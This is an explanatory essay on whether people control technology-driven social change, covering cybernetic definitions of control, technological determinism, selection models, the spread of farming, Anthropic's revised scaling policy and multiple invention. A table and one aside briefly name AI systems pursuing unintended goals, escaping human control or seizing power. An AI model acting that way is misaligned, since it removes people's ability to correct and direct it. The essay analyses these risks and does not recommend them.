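# Human control over social change driven by technology, and how its absence differs from losing control to AI

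## What it means to control social change

Farming, printing and the car changed how whole societies live, but no person or group chose any of those changes as a whole. They grew out of smaller choices, such as planting a field or buying a car. Historians and philosophers have long asked whether people can instead decide what their society will become and then bring it about. The question has come up again with artificial intelligence (AI), because many people who worry about advanced AI describe the danger as humanity losing control of its future.

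That description assumes that humanity has such control to lose, and history gives some reason to doubt it. Nobody ten thousand years ago decided that farming should replace foraging, that states should grow up around farming, or that social ranks should harden. Nor did the people who lived through industrialisation choose the modern world, and few of them can have understood what was happening. As long as societies compete hard and customs drift without anyone directing them, no generation chooses the future its descendants get. "Unsteered change" is social change that results from many separate decisions and that nobody chose as a whole. Whether people controlled a change is a separate question from whether it improved life, since unsteered change can turn out well and chosen change can turn out badly.

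### Setting goals and getting them

Much of the writing about losing control to AI never defines control, according to Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, defines someone as in control if they can "set plausibly attainable goals" and then reach them reliably, provided that the goals would not have come about anyway. A goal is any state of the world that someone wants. Under this definition, a person who hopes to win the lottery has no control over winning, because they cannot win reliably without cheating. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do. A thermostat that holds an office at 20°C does not control the temperature, because the person at the dial chose the 20 degrees.

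Chin and colleagues give four requirements for control, which they draw largely from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of feedback and regulation. One of their examples, a delivery company, can illustrate all four.

The company must be able to set goals and revise them. It wants parcels to arrive on time and at a cost that leaves a profit. When bad weather closes a road and a truck can't follow its plan, the company has to send the goods another way, delay them or cancel the delivery. If it could not drop the old plan, it would keep failing to carry it out.

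Control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Parcel dispatchers, for example, find out where the trucks are and which roads are open, choose what to do, instruct the drivers, and then check what changed. How well this works depends on how accurately the dispatchers understand the situation. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby that a good regulator must have a model of whatever it regulates. Such a model is much harder to build for a society than for parcel delivery, because the effects of a new technology may take decades to appear.

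Control also requires capacity, or what Ashby called requisite variety. The range of responses must match the range of disturbances. A delivery company with just enough trucks for an ordinary week will fail in the week before Christmas, however well its dispatchers plan. Only the capacity the company will use counts, and this can be much less than what it has, as when its rules keep spare trucks in the garage.

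Finally, the goals of the parts must agree sufficiently with the goals of the whole. A delivery company does not need its drivers to share all its aims, and a driver's wish to learn the guitar doesn't matter to it unless he practises on shift. Where drivers' goals do affect the work, the company can align them with its own, for example by paying a bonus for parcels that arrive on time. But agreement can reduce capacity, because a driver who must follow a fixed route cannot improvise when a bridge closes. Chin and colleagues regard this trade-off as common, though not universal, when a larger body works through smaller ones that have their own goals.

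People can control an outcome without controlling every detail, as a shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes without directing each sheep. They can also have control over one goal but not another. Chin and colleagues express this as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), where *g* is a goal and *s* is a system (whatever means someone has of pursuing the goal). Its value is "yes" when the goal is attainable and the system is good enough to reach it reliably. Someone controls *g* if they have available some *s* for which the value is "yes". A claim about who is in control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the goal.

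### Whose control, and over what

Influence is weaker than control. A person influences what happens by making a difference to it, whether or not they intended the result. Someone who drops a match in a dry forest has a great deal of influence over the forest, but a minute later they cannot control the fire. Much of the disagreement about whether people "shape" technology comes from confusing the two, since evidence that a person's decision mattered is evidence of influence but may not be evidence of control.

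Control over a machine also differs from control over what the machine does to society. The essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* traces the narrower idea to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who worried about programs that learn to outplay their designers and machines that carry out commands literally, with results nobody wanted. Later critics asked whose needs a technology serves and who has a say in its design. A society could solve Wiener's problem completely and still not choose its own direction, just as drivers in full control of their cars can still end up in a traffic jam.

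Control over one's own life also differs from control over where society is going. A forager could decide where to camp and whom to live with, but had no say in whether farming would spread. Individual control, meaning control that one person holds, can be of either kind, but most people have far more control over their own lives.

Collective control belongs to a group that can form a shared goal and act on it, such as a state, or several states under a treaty. It is doubtful that humanity as a whole is such a group. Chin and colleagues write that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" in setting and achieving its goals, a rosier view of the past than the case of farming suggests. Yet they also describe humanity as having no locus of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. They can hold both views because they allow an observer to infer a group's goals from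 its behaviour, much as one might say that mathematics aims to discover mathematical truths although nobody gave it that aim.

Applied to humanity, this standard seems too broad. If the goal is whatever the behaviour points towards, then farming and all its consequences count as something humanity set out to get and got, and it is hard to say what failure would have looked like. They write, for example, that Christianity began to flourish in third-century Rome after Christians cared for the sick during the Plague of Cyprian while pagans left them for dead, and the population saw that Christian ideals served it better. But the same facts could also mean that more Christians survived and nobody chose a new direction for Rome. Their case is stronger for the Kyoto Protocol and the United Nations' development goals, which are collective goal-setting whatever their results, because identifiable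 governments agreed on a stated aim.

Driving illustrates these distinctions. A driver has considerable control over her own movements. She also has a little influence on her city, because each extra car lengthens traffic queues and gives shops another reason to move to the edge of town. But she does not intend the congestion or the shops' move, and she could not prevent either by staying at home.

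A car manufacturer is a group with a common purpose, and it often meets the goals it sets for its models, prices and sales. It may also have a very large influence on where people live, but it does not control this. If it withdrew a popular model out of concern for city centres, a rival would probably sell a similar one.

A city controls its streets, parking and buses, which gives it partial control over its shape over decades. It has less control over what is already built. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who has worked on AI governance at Google DeepMind, made this point about American cities in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Once a city has spread out, it is hard to restore a dense centre that suits pedestrians.

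A state has the widest control of the four. It can license drivers, tax fuel, build motorways and require seat belts in every new car. But Dafoe observes that people could in principle have invented the seat belt before the car, and that they instead waited decades for it. A government that wanted its country to depend less on cars would have to keep to that goal through several elections, while ministries, firms and voters pursued their own goals. Governments chose large parts of the car-dependent society, above all motorways, but it is much harder to find anyone who intended the whole result, including long commutes and emptied high streets.

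### Technological determinism and its critics

If nobody steered these changes, technology may have driven them. Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic, shapes society, or both. People who hold these views often also claim that technology's most important effects are unintended. These claims are independent. For example, someone could believe that inventions arrive in a fixed order but that societies are free to use them as they like.

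Karl Marx gave the classic statement of the view that technology determines the form of society: "The hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", and the steam-mill, society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, asked how far this is true. He thought that production technology advances along one main path, because each stage needs knowledge and skills from earlier stages. James Watt's steam engine, for instance, had to wait until people could cast large iron cylinders accurately. He also thought that technology shapes work. Craftsmen in the hand-mill's era could work at home and at varying times, whereas steam-mill workers had to be at the factory on its schedule. But the Soviet Union called itself socialist while using technology much like that of old-fashioned capitalism, so technology alone did not determine who owned the machinery. Heilbroner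 settled on a "soft determinism" and admitted that his evidence for the fixed sequence fell well short of proof.

Feenberg's *From Essentialism to Constructivism* describes how determinism, in both hopeful and gloomy forms, spread widely through the humanities and social sciences after the Second World War. The historian Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", which people merely serve. The French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, roughly the rule of whatever works best. People still choose, he argued, but under pressure to take the functional option. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) studied the idea of technology out of control as a theme in political thought. He feared that societies that adopt one invention after another will drift amid consequences that nobody foresaw.

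*Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) defends Ellul and Winner against caricature, using a distinction from the political scientist Bruce Bimber. Nomological determinism is the view that technology drives social change in predictable, law-like ways. Normative determinism is the view that technology advances unchecked because societies let it, by judging inventions on efficiency and profit alone and leaving the choice among them to engineers, firms and markets. Dotson places Ellul and Winner in the normative camp and doubts that serious scholars ever held the nomological view.

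The difference matters for control because if there were laws of technological development, goals that ran against them would be unattainable, whereas on the normative view the goals may be attainable but people fail to set them. Dotson adds that belief in determinism can itself cause this failure. His example is the word "agribusiness", which its promoters in mid-twentieth-century America used to present large-scale industrial farming as the inevitable next stage. He argues that once farmers, voters and officials accepted this, the alternatives dropped out of political discussion and policy moved towards subsidies for corporate farming. He calls this one factor among several, and its size is hard to judge because big farms also had economic advantages.

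From about the 1980s, a new generation of scholars, the social constructivists, rejected this approach and argued that social groups shape technology. They studied particular inventions in detail and found people with rival interests and ideas, and many dead ends. The bicycle, for example, could have ended up looking different. They saw no autonomous "Machine" directing events. Some came close to saying that people always have a choice, and "determinist" became mainly an insult.

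Winner objected that the constructivists had become so interested in where technologies come from that they neglected what technologies do. A technology's effects can differ widely from the purposes that shaped it. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* points out that military and bureaucratic needs shaped the early computer, which hippies then used for their own purposes. People are also tempted to infer intentions from effects. Later work discredited the well-known story that the New York planner Robert Moses had bridges on Long Island built too low for buses to keep poor and Black residents away from the beaches, although nobody doubts his prejudices. Whatever the intention, a bridge too low for buses has the same effect on their passengers.

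Dafoe's contribution was to sort the determinist claims into types and to ask when each one holds. As he explained them to 80,000 Hours, they differ a good deal in what they imply about control:

- Technological politics is the pursuit of political aims through design. Planners laid out the straight boulevards of Paris partly so that cavalry could reach rioters quickly. Here technology shapes society, and somebody is in control of it.
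- Technological momentum is the tendency of a system to keep going once people have sunk money and skill into it, as with the spread-out American city. People may have had control at the start and lost it later. Dafoe suspects that scholars overstate many such cases, because the path that won was often the better one on its costs and benefits.
- Unintended consequences are Winner's drifting sea. Individual decisions have plenty of influence here, and nobody has control.
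- Long-run trends, such as the steady growth in the energy that civilisations can harness, seem to continue whatever particular people want. Dafoe explains them by economic and military competition. Technology only opens a door, in his phrase, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

He also argues that the two schools talked past each other because they worked at different scales. Scholars who look closely at individual decisions tend to become constructivists, while those who look at centuries tend to become determinists. He compares this to a dispute about water in which some scientists study wind, others study thrown rocks, and both groups can show how these make waves. If someone then reports that the water level follows the Moon, they would be wrong to dismiss the finding merely because nobody can yet explain how the Moon affects the water.

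The analogy is a fair reply to anyone who rejects large patterns out of hand, but it would take separate evidence to show that competition plays the Moon's role in social change. The analogy also fits well with the definition of control above, under which people can have firm control at one level and none at another. For example, an engineer may decide exactly how a bicycle looks even though nobody decides whether the country will industrialise.

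### Where control could fail

The explanations for unsteered change, and the fears about AI, can be sorted by the requirement of control that each would defeat.

| Mechanism | What happens | Requirement that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Selection pressure | Some practices or groups spread because they outcompete others, whatever people prefer | Capacity: one group cannot absorb the pressure from its rivals |
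| Cultural drift | Norms and values change, and neither selection nor anyone's plan directs them | Goal-setting: the goals themselves move |
| Multiple discovery | Two or more people or teams make the same invention independently | Capacity: one inventor's refusal does not keep the invention out of the world |
| Unforeseen effects | The consequences of a technology become visible only after people have adopted it | The loop, at the sensing stage |
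| Coordination failure | All parties get an outcome they like less than one they could have reached by acting together | Agreement between the parts and the whole |
| Lock-in | An earlier choice becomes too costly to reverse | Resetting goals |
| Misalignment | An AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend | Agreement between the parts and the whole |
| AI loss of control | AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it | The loop, at the acting stage, and capacity |
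| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and human influence shrinks without any AI seizing power | Capacity, and eventually goal-setting |

Sorting failures by requirement is imprecise because, as Chin and colleagues concede, the requirements overlap. A person who keeps pursuing a bad goal could also be described as failing to reset it. Still, the remedy depends on which requirement has failed. A country that adopts a weapon because its neighbours have it will gain little from more careful deliberation at home, because it lacks the capacity to refuse the weapon alone. A treaty might make refusal possible. If instead people have stopped setting goals because they believe the outcome is inevitable, as Dotson thinks happened with American farming, persuading them otherwise could restore some control without a treaty.

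## How competition and cultural drift change societies without anyone's choice

Competition between societies can determine how people live even when nobody involved wants the result. The argument for this is modeled on evolutionary biology, with practices such as planting grain or drafting soldiers spreading instead of genes.

Groups differ in ways that affect how many people they can feed, how much wealth they can raise or how well they can fight. Groups with an advantage of this kind grow faster than their neighbours and push them off their land, or the neighbours copy them to avoid that fate. If children mostly keep up their parents' practices, the advantageous practice becomes more common with each generation. Eventually nearly everyone lives under it, including many people who would have preferred the old way. Their preference affects the outcome only if it changes how fast a group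 grows or how many people leave it.

Dafoe explains long-run trends with a version of this argument that he calls military–economic adaptationism, in which competition confines technology and society to a narrow set of paths. He treats it as a special case of sociotechnical selectionism, a broader theory in which many kinds of pressures determine which technologies and institutions survive. When buyers' tastes select between two bicycle designs, the outcome depends on who the buyers happen to be, much as the social constructivists found. Taste has less influence when war and trade select between whole societies.

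### How fast a small advantage spreads

A simple model shows how little advantage a practice needs. Suppose that two groups share a region and that one of them has a practice that makes its population grow 0.5% a year faster. Let *p* be the fraction of the region's people who follow the practice. The odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are then the size of one group divided by the size of the other. If the difference in growth rates is *s*, the odds after *t* years are

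*p*(*t*)/(1 − *p*(*t*)) = [*p*(0)/(1 − *p*(0))] × e^(*st*).

When a practice spreads from 1% to 99% of the population, its odds rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so if the odds grow at a continuous rate of 0.005 per year, the spread takes about 1,840 years.

Hardly anyone alive during most of that time would notice the change. The practice goes from 1% of the population to 1.6% in the first century, and it takes more than 900 years to reach half. The time needed is inversely proportional to the advantage, so the same spread takes about 9,200 years with an advantage of 0.1% a year and about 184 years with an advantage of 5%.

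The model can account for preferences by letting people leave. If 0.1% of the people who follow the practice switch to the other group each year, the practice levels off at 80% of the population instead of taking over. If 0.5% or more switch each year, it dies out. In general, it levels off at 1 − *m*/*s*, where *m* is the fraction who leave each year. So even a mild dislike can matter a good deal if people can act on it. But leaving tends to get harder as the practice spreads. For example, farmers who want to go back to foraging may find that other farmers have ploughed the land they would need.

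The weakest assumption is that the advantage stays the same for 1,840 years. If a new technology eliminates the advantage after 50 years, a practice that began with 10% of the population will have reached only about 12.5%. To go from 1% to 99% in 50 years, a practice would need an advantage of about 18% a year, far more than differences in births and deaths can produce. A practice that spreads that quickly must do so mainly by conquest or copying.

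### When both sides adopt and both lose

Copying another society can be as hard to refuse as conquest, even though it seems more like a choice. Suppose two neighbouring societies, A and B, each decide whether to keep a standing army. Neither wants the taxes and the drill, but an army would let either seize land from an undefended neighbour. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

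| | B declines | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A declines** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B declines, A does better by adopting (4 rather than 3). If B adopts, A still does better by adopting (1 rather than 0). B faces the same choice, so both adopt and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had declined. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A and B would adopt even if both understood this, because they have no way to bind each other to declining.

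But the result depends on the payoffs. If walls and mountains made it impossible to take land by force, an army would be an expense with no benefit, and neither society would raise one. If the two expected to face the same choice every year and could watch each other's barracks, each might go without an army as long as the other did. So to show that competition took away a choice, one has to show that there were rivals, that any of them would have been worse off refusing alone, and that they had no workable way to refuse together.

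### The spread of farming

The standard historical example is the spread of farming, which Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* explains by competition for land. Farming yields more food than foraging from the same area, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when growing populations fought over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone in the world farmed.

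Early farmers seem to have been more malnourished and diseased than foragers, according to work by Larsen (1995) and Lambert (2009) that Assadi cites. This fits the argument, because competition for land favors societies that grow more food per acre, even if each person has less to eat. A valley with a thousand badly fed people can send out more fighters than one with fifty well-fed people.

The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race," but Assadi argues that it wasn't a mistake, since no one chose it for humanity. Stone Age people couldn't coordinate across continents, and some would have had to keep refusing to farm for millennia while their neighbours multiplied. Farming also began independently in several parts of the world, so one region's refusal would not have kept it from the others.

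People seem to have come to favour rank, slavery and a settled life largely after they took up farming, so they probably didn't start farming to get them.

The evidence that early farming harmed people is stronger than the evidence about how it spread. Poor health among early farmers shows that a practice can spread while making people worse off in at least one important way. It doesn't settle whether farmers displaced foragers or foragers copied farmers. If foragers mostly copied, they may have wanted something farming offered, such as a store of grain for the winter, and local choice would then have played a larger part than a war over land suggests. Assadi says only that competition is a plausible interpretation of results such as those Sokal and colleagues published in 1991. His judgement that most people would have turned farming down is also a guess, though a reasonable one.

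### Three ways out of an "evolutionary future"

Assadi thinks the same thing could happen again. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, but it must differ lastingly and significantly from what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand. A compromise that leaves everybody a little dissatisfied still counts as chosen, and so does competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as elections.

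He gives three preconditions: there is no world government, no strong coordination among many parties, and no strong advantage for defence over attack. If any one of these did not hold, people could in principle choose how their societies change.

A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Assadi imagines national elites gradually ceding power to it, or one country conquering the rest after its economy pulls far ahead. Industrialisation took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and he suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to something like 95%. But Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative rise would take a country from 15% to only about 75%. Assadi also doubts that wealth alone would be enough, since North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but,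 thanks to nuclear weapons and artillery, far more than a twentieth of its political influence. A world government would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition could shape most of the time that remained.

Coordination without a government is possible on a small scale. Assadi takes an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom: in the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting place, moved along one spot each day, and policed the system themselves. Coordination is harder for states. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed territory accordingly. The division makes the favoured country stronger, so it can demand more later. The other country, foreseeing this, may prefer to fight.

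Technology might help with such problems, for instance by holding large deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks an agreement, but it might also help people cheat. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to check nuclear warheads honestly but passed fakes. The winning program accepted objects containing very little fissile material.

If defence is strong enough, a group can ignore its rivals and survive, so nobody needs to coordinate. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents, and Assadi thinks this may have been because farmers could not yet reach them by sea. He mentions that the distances of outer space could protect groups in a similar way in the future.

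These conditions give him a lower bound on the probability that humanity fails to choose its future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who put the three at 80%, 70% and 70% would have to accept a probability of at least 39%. Assadi argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the three escapes will appear, though he doesn't argue for particular numbers.

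The inequality holds only if an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three escapes are missing. This is the premise most open to doubt, because competition might push the world toward a future that many people would have chosen anyway, or might be too weak to push it in any particular direction. A world government makes choice possible, but its leaders could still choose badly through ignorance. Assadi sets aside whether anyone could know enough to choose well. The sum also leaves out extinction and a seizure of power by AI, either of which would lower the overall probability.

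### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

AI developers are a current example of people under such pressure who have explained themselves in writing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if its models reached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

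The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic wrote that the danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated an executive's remark to *TIME* that it made no sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead."

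This is the adoption game, except that Anthropic acted in anticipation. It changed its policy because it expected a rival to overtake it if it paused, and it acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic's (2026) announcement also gave reasons other than competition. The company's capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A firm with no competitors would still have had trouble with the tests. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to build.

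Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that his main motive was to correct design flaws. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, and he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. He also argued that the race doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity.

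In the game above, each side would also exploit the other's restraint. Karnofsky may be making the stronger claim that some companies would rather race than have everyone stop, because stopping would keep them in second place. If so, his disagreement with the company's official account matters, because both sides in a prisoner's dilemma gain from a binding agreement, whereas a side that prefers the race has to be paid or compelled to stop.

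Anthropic has retained some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short. In effect, it promises to hold back when it would lose little by doing so or when the others hold back too. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was also conditional, because an escape clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. They conclude that being honest about this is better than making a promise the company would not keep. But they also think that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation.

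Other critics were angrier. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and had made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Habryka nevertheless thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it. On this view, the company was to blame for making the promise and benefiting from it.

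Thezvi also worried that when a leading company endorses the logic of the race, it emboldens everyone else who wants to go ahead. Dotson made a similar point about American farming, where the belief that change was inevitable helped bring it about. It is hard to say how much of the pressure on Anthropic came from rivals and how much from such beliefs. A practice that restrains its users can evidently spread by copying too, at least while it requires little sacrifice. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them.

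Later in the year Anthropic did slow down. In September its chief executive called for the whole industry to do the same, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned of a commercially driven "race to the bottom". On 18 November the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicised a statement accusing the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about. Twelve days later Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

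Amodei called the six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a lead of a few months can use part of it for safety work without falling behind, so a short delay is compatible with strong competitive pressure. It would be stronger evidence against the selection argument if Anthropic stopped for longer than its lead while its rivals carried on, and lost nothing by it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence of the long-run effect on the company. Thezvi had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and suffered an important loss by doing so. Six weeks probably does not meet that standard, but Amodei said the delay would be extended if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory.

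### When selection is weak

Much of modern life does not look like a struggle for survival, and rich societies can keep practices that would have ruined poor ones. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. These countries could probably become more competitive by relaxing the rules, but they don't. Constitutions and religions have also lasted for centuries without obviously being the most efficient available.

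Assadi offers two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, if there is a limit to how much wealth people can get from a fixed stock of resources, incomes must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push people back towards subsistence. Second, selection may take full effect if technical progress slows down. Technology now changes too quickly for that to happen. The model above gives the same result, since an advantage that lasts only 50 years barely changes the population.

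The economist Robin Hanson thinks that when selection pressure on societies weakens, people mostly get cultural drift rather than more control. Harsh conditions once eliminated customs that weakened the societies that held them. With that pressure reduced, norms and values can drift. Hanson blames much of the drift of the past few centuries on capitalism, because it changed the parts of life it controlled faster than other parts, such as government, could adapt.

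As with selection, nobody chooses where cultural drift takes a society's values, even though each person may sincerely hold the values of their time and have some small influence on what the next generation believes. A society whose goals change every few decades cannot carry out a plan that takes two centuries, even if no rival interferes.

Hanson is sceptical about long-term plans. In *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much* he compares humanity to someone clinging to a log in a fast river at night, who should look for the rocks just ahead and the few places they can reach instead of wishing for a different river. He argues that people coordinate less well over larger distances and longer times, and that organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead. He concludes that the present world is very nearly what it would have been if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it.

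Hanson's claim about coordination is plausible, but it does not fully support his conclusion that the world would look nearly the same without the people who tried to shape it. Nobody can rerun history without them, and the founders of religions and constitutions seem to be counterexamples. Hanson could answer that these founders had influence but not control, because their followers seldom built what they had in mind. This is a fair reply for some of them, but it does not show that their absence would have made little difference.

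More recently Hanson has proposed to fight drift by steering culture deliberately. People would have to learn how to manage cultural change, perhaps by practising on companies, and then build governments that reliably achieve the goals they are given. They would also have to come to value the adaptive success of their own societies, which he considers the hardest part. This is an odd sort of control, because a society that adopted the programme would steer towards whatever helps it survive and spread, which is roughly where selection would have taken it. People who object to an evolutionary future because they dislike the destination would therefore gain little from this kind of control.

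### How long selection takes to win

Societies with similar technology in similar places often have different customs, so technology and competition don't settle everything. For centuries far more people have been vegetarian in India than in China, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops are closer to India's. Most of Europe has been Christian, and most of the Middle East Muslim, for more than a thousand years. These differences are important. Anyone who cares about the suffering of farmed animals, for example, will think the number of vegetarians in a country of India's size matters a great deal.

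Such cases are strong evidence against the idea that a society's level of technology determines its culture, but weaker evidence against the selection argument, which applies only to practices that affect population size, wealth or military strength. If vegetarian and meat-eating societies grow and fight about equally well, *s* is close to zero and the difference can last indefinitely. If eating meat gives an advantage of 0.1% a year, under the formula vegetarianism can survive for thousands of years before it disappears.

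This argument risks explaining too much. A defender could call every custom that persists neutral and every custom that vanishes a handicap, and then no evidence could count against the theory. To test it fairly, researchers would have to estimate a practice's advantage from something other than its success, such as the food it yields or the soldiers it supports, and then see whether it spread at about the expected rate. Farming suits this test reasonably well because its yield per acre is a reason to expect it to spread, even without knowing that it did, but it is harder to predict whether vegetarianism would spread.

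Adding chance to the model gives a rough estimate of how long selection takes to outweigh it. Suppose that chance pushes the popularity of a practice up or down each year, independently of the year before. After *t* years, selection has shifted the logarithm of the odds by *st*, while chance has typically shifted it by *σ*√*t*, where *s* is the practice's yearly advantage and *σ* is the size of a typical yearly push. Selection therefore overtakes chance after about (*σ*/*s*)² years. For example, if half the population follows a practice and chance moves that share by a little over one percentage point in a typical year, *σ* is 0.05. Selection then overtakes chance after about a century if the advantage is 0.5% a year, and after about 2,500 years if it is 0.1%.

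Real customs drift less freely than the calculation assumes, because parents, priests and laws preserve them, and real advantages appear and disappear as technology changes. Still, the calculation fits the broad historical pattern. Over a few centuries, accidents of culture can outweigh weak selection, and neighbouring civilisations can differ in diet and religion throughout recorded history. Over ten thousand years, strong advantages dominate. A typical society of the year 1000 differed enormously from one of 10,000 BC, and most of the differences, including towns, armies and tax collectors, would have been impossible without farming.

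## Whether anyone chooses which technologies are invented

Competition can only spread practices that somebody has already thought of. If people could decide which technologies to invent, they would have some control over social change before competition started. But Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This gives readers a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make it wrong.

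The argument begins, as Heilbroner's did, with the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. These dependencies form a tree that people discover rather than design.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that people have little choice over the order in which technologies are invented, because technologies tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used worldwide to smelt aluminium. Barnett and colleagues also estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed in about 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

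When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. Barnett and colleagues infer from such similarities that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Finally, they argue that if a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage over competitors, attempts to prevent it will only delay it. They expect AI that replaces human workers entirely to be such a technology, so they conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten it.

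This conclusion combines four separate claims. For the telephone, they are that people were bound to invent it eventually, that they were bound to do so in the 1870s, that it had to work much as Bell's did, and that it had to change society as it did. The last claim doesn't follow from the others. In Budapest, from 1893, subscribers used the telephone to listen to news and concerts, much as later generations used radio.

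### How often inventors duplicate one another

For over a century, sociologists have collected cases of multiple discovery, in which people independently make the same discovery. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 in 1922, and Robert Merton had about 260 by 1961. Merton noticed that many people had also arrived at the idea of multiple discovery independently. He even suggested, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those with only one known discoverer.

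Such lists show that duplication happens, but not how often, because the people who compiled them went looking for duplicates. Estimating a rate requires choosing the inventions first and then checking each for rivals. The writer Brian Potter did this in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, using about 190 inventions dated between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He found more than one plausibly independent effort for 105 of them (55%), and more than one success or near-success for 72 (38%). The rate didn't clearly change over time or differ much between types of invention, such as chemical and mechanical.

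Studies of ordinary research give far lower figures. The economist Matt Clancy reviewed several in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance of being beaten on a given project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, found that more than one team had independently worked out the structures of 2.9% of proteins. American patent officials decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications in the same period.

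Part of the gap between 38% and 3% is probably real, because important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Potter's list contains only inventions that changed history, so we can infer little from it about the average patent. Clancy concludes that central scientific and technical knowledge is fairly safe from the loss of any one discoverer, but that less central knowledge is not.

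He thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter offers weak evidence against this worry. His list includes inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of duplication.

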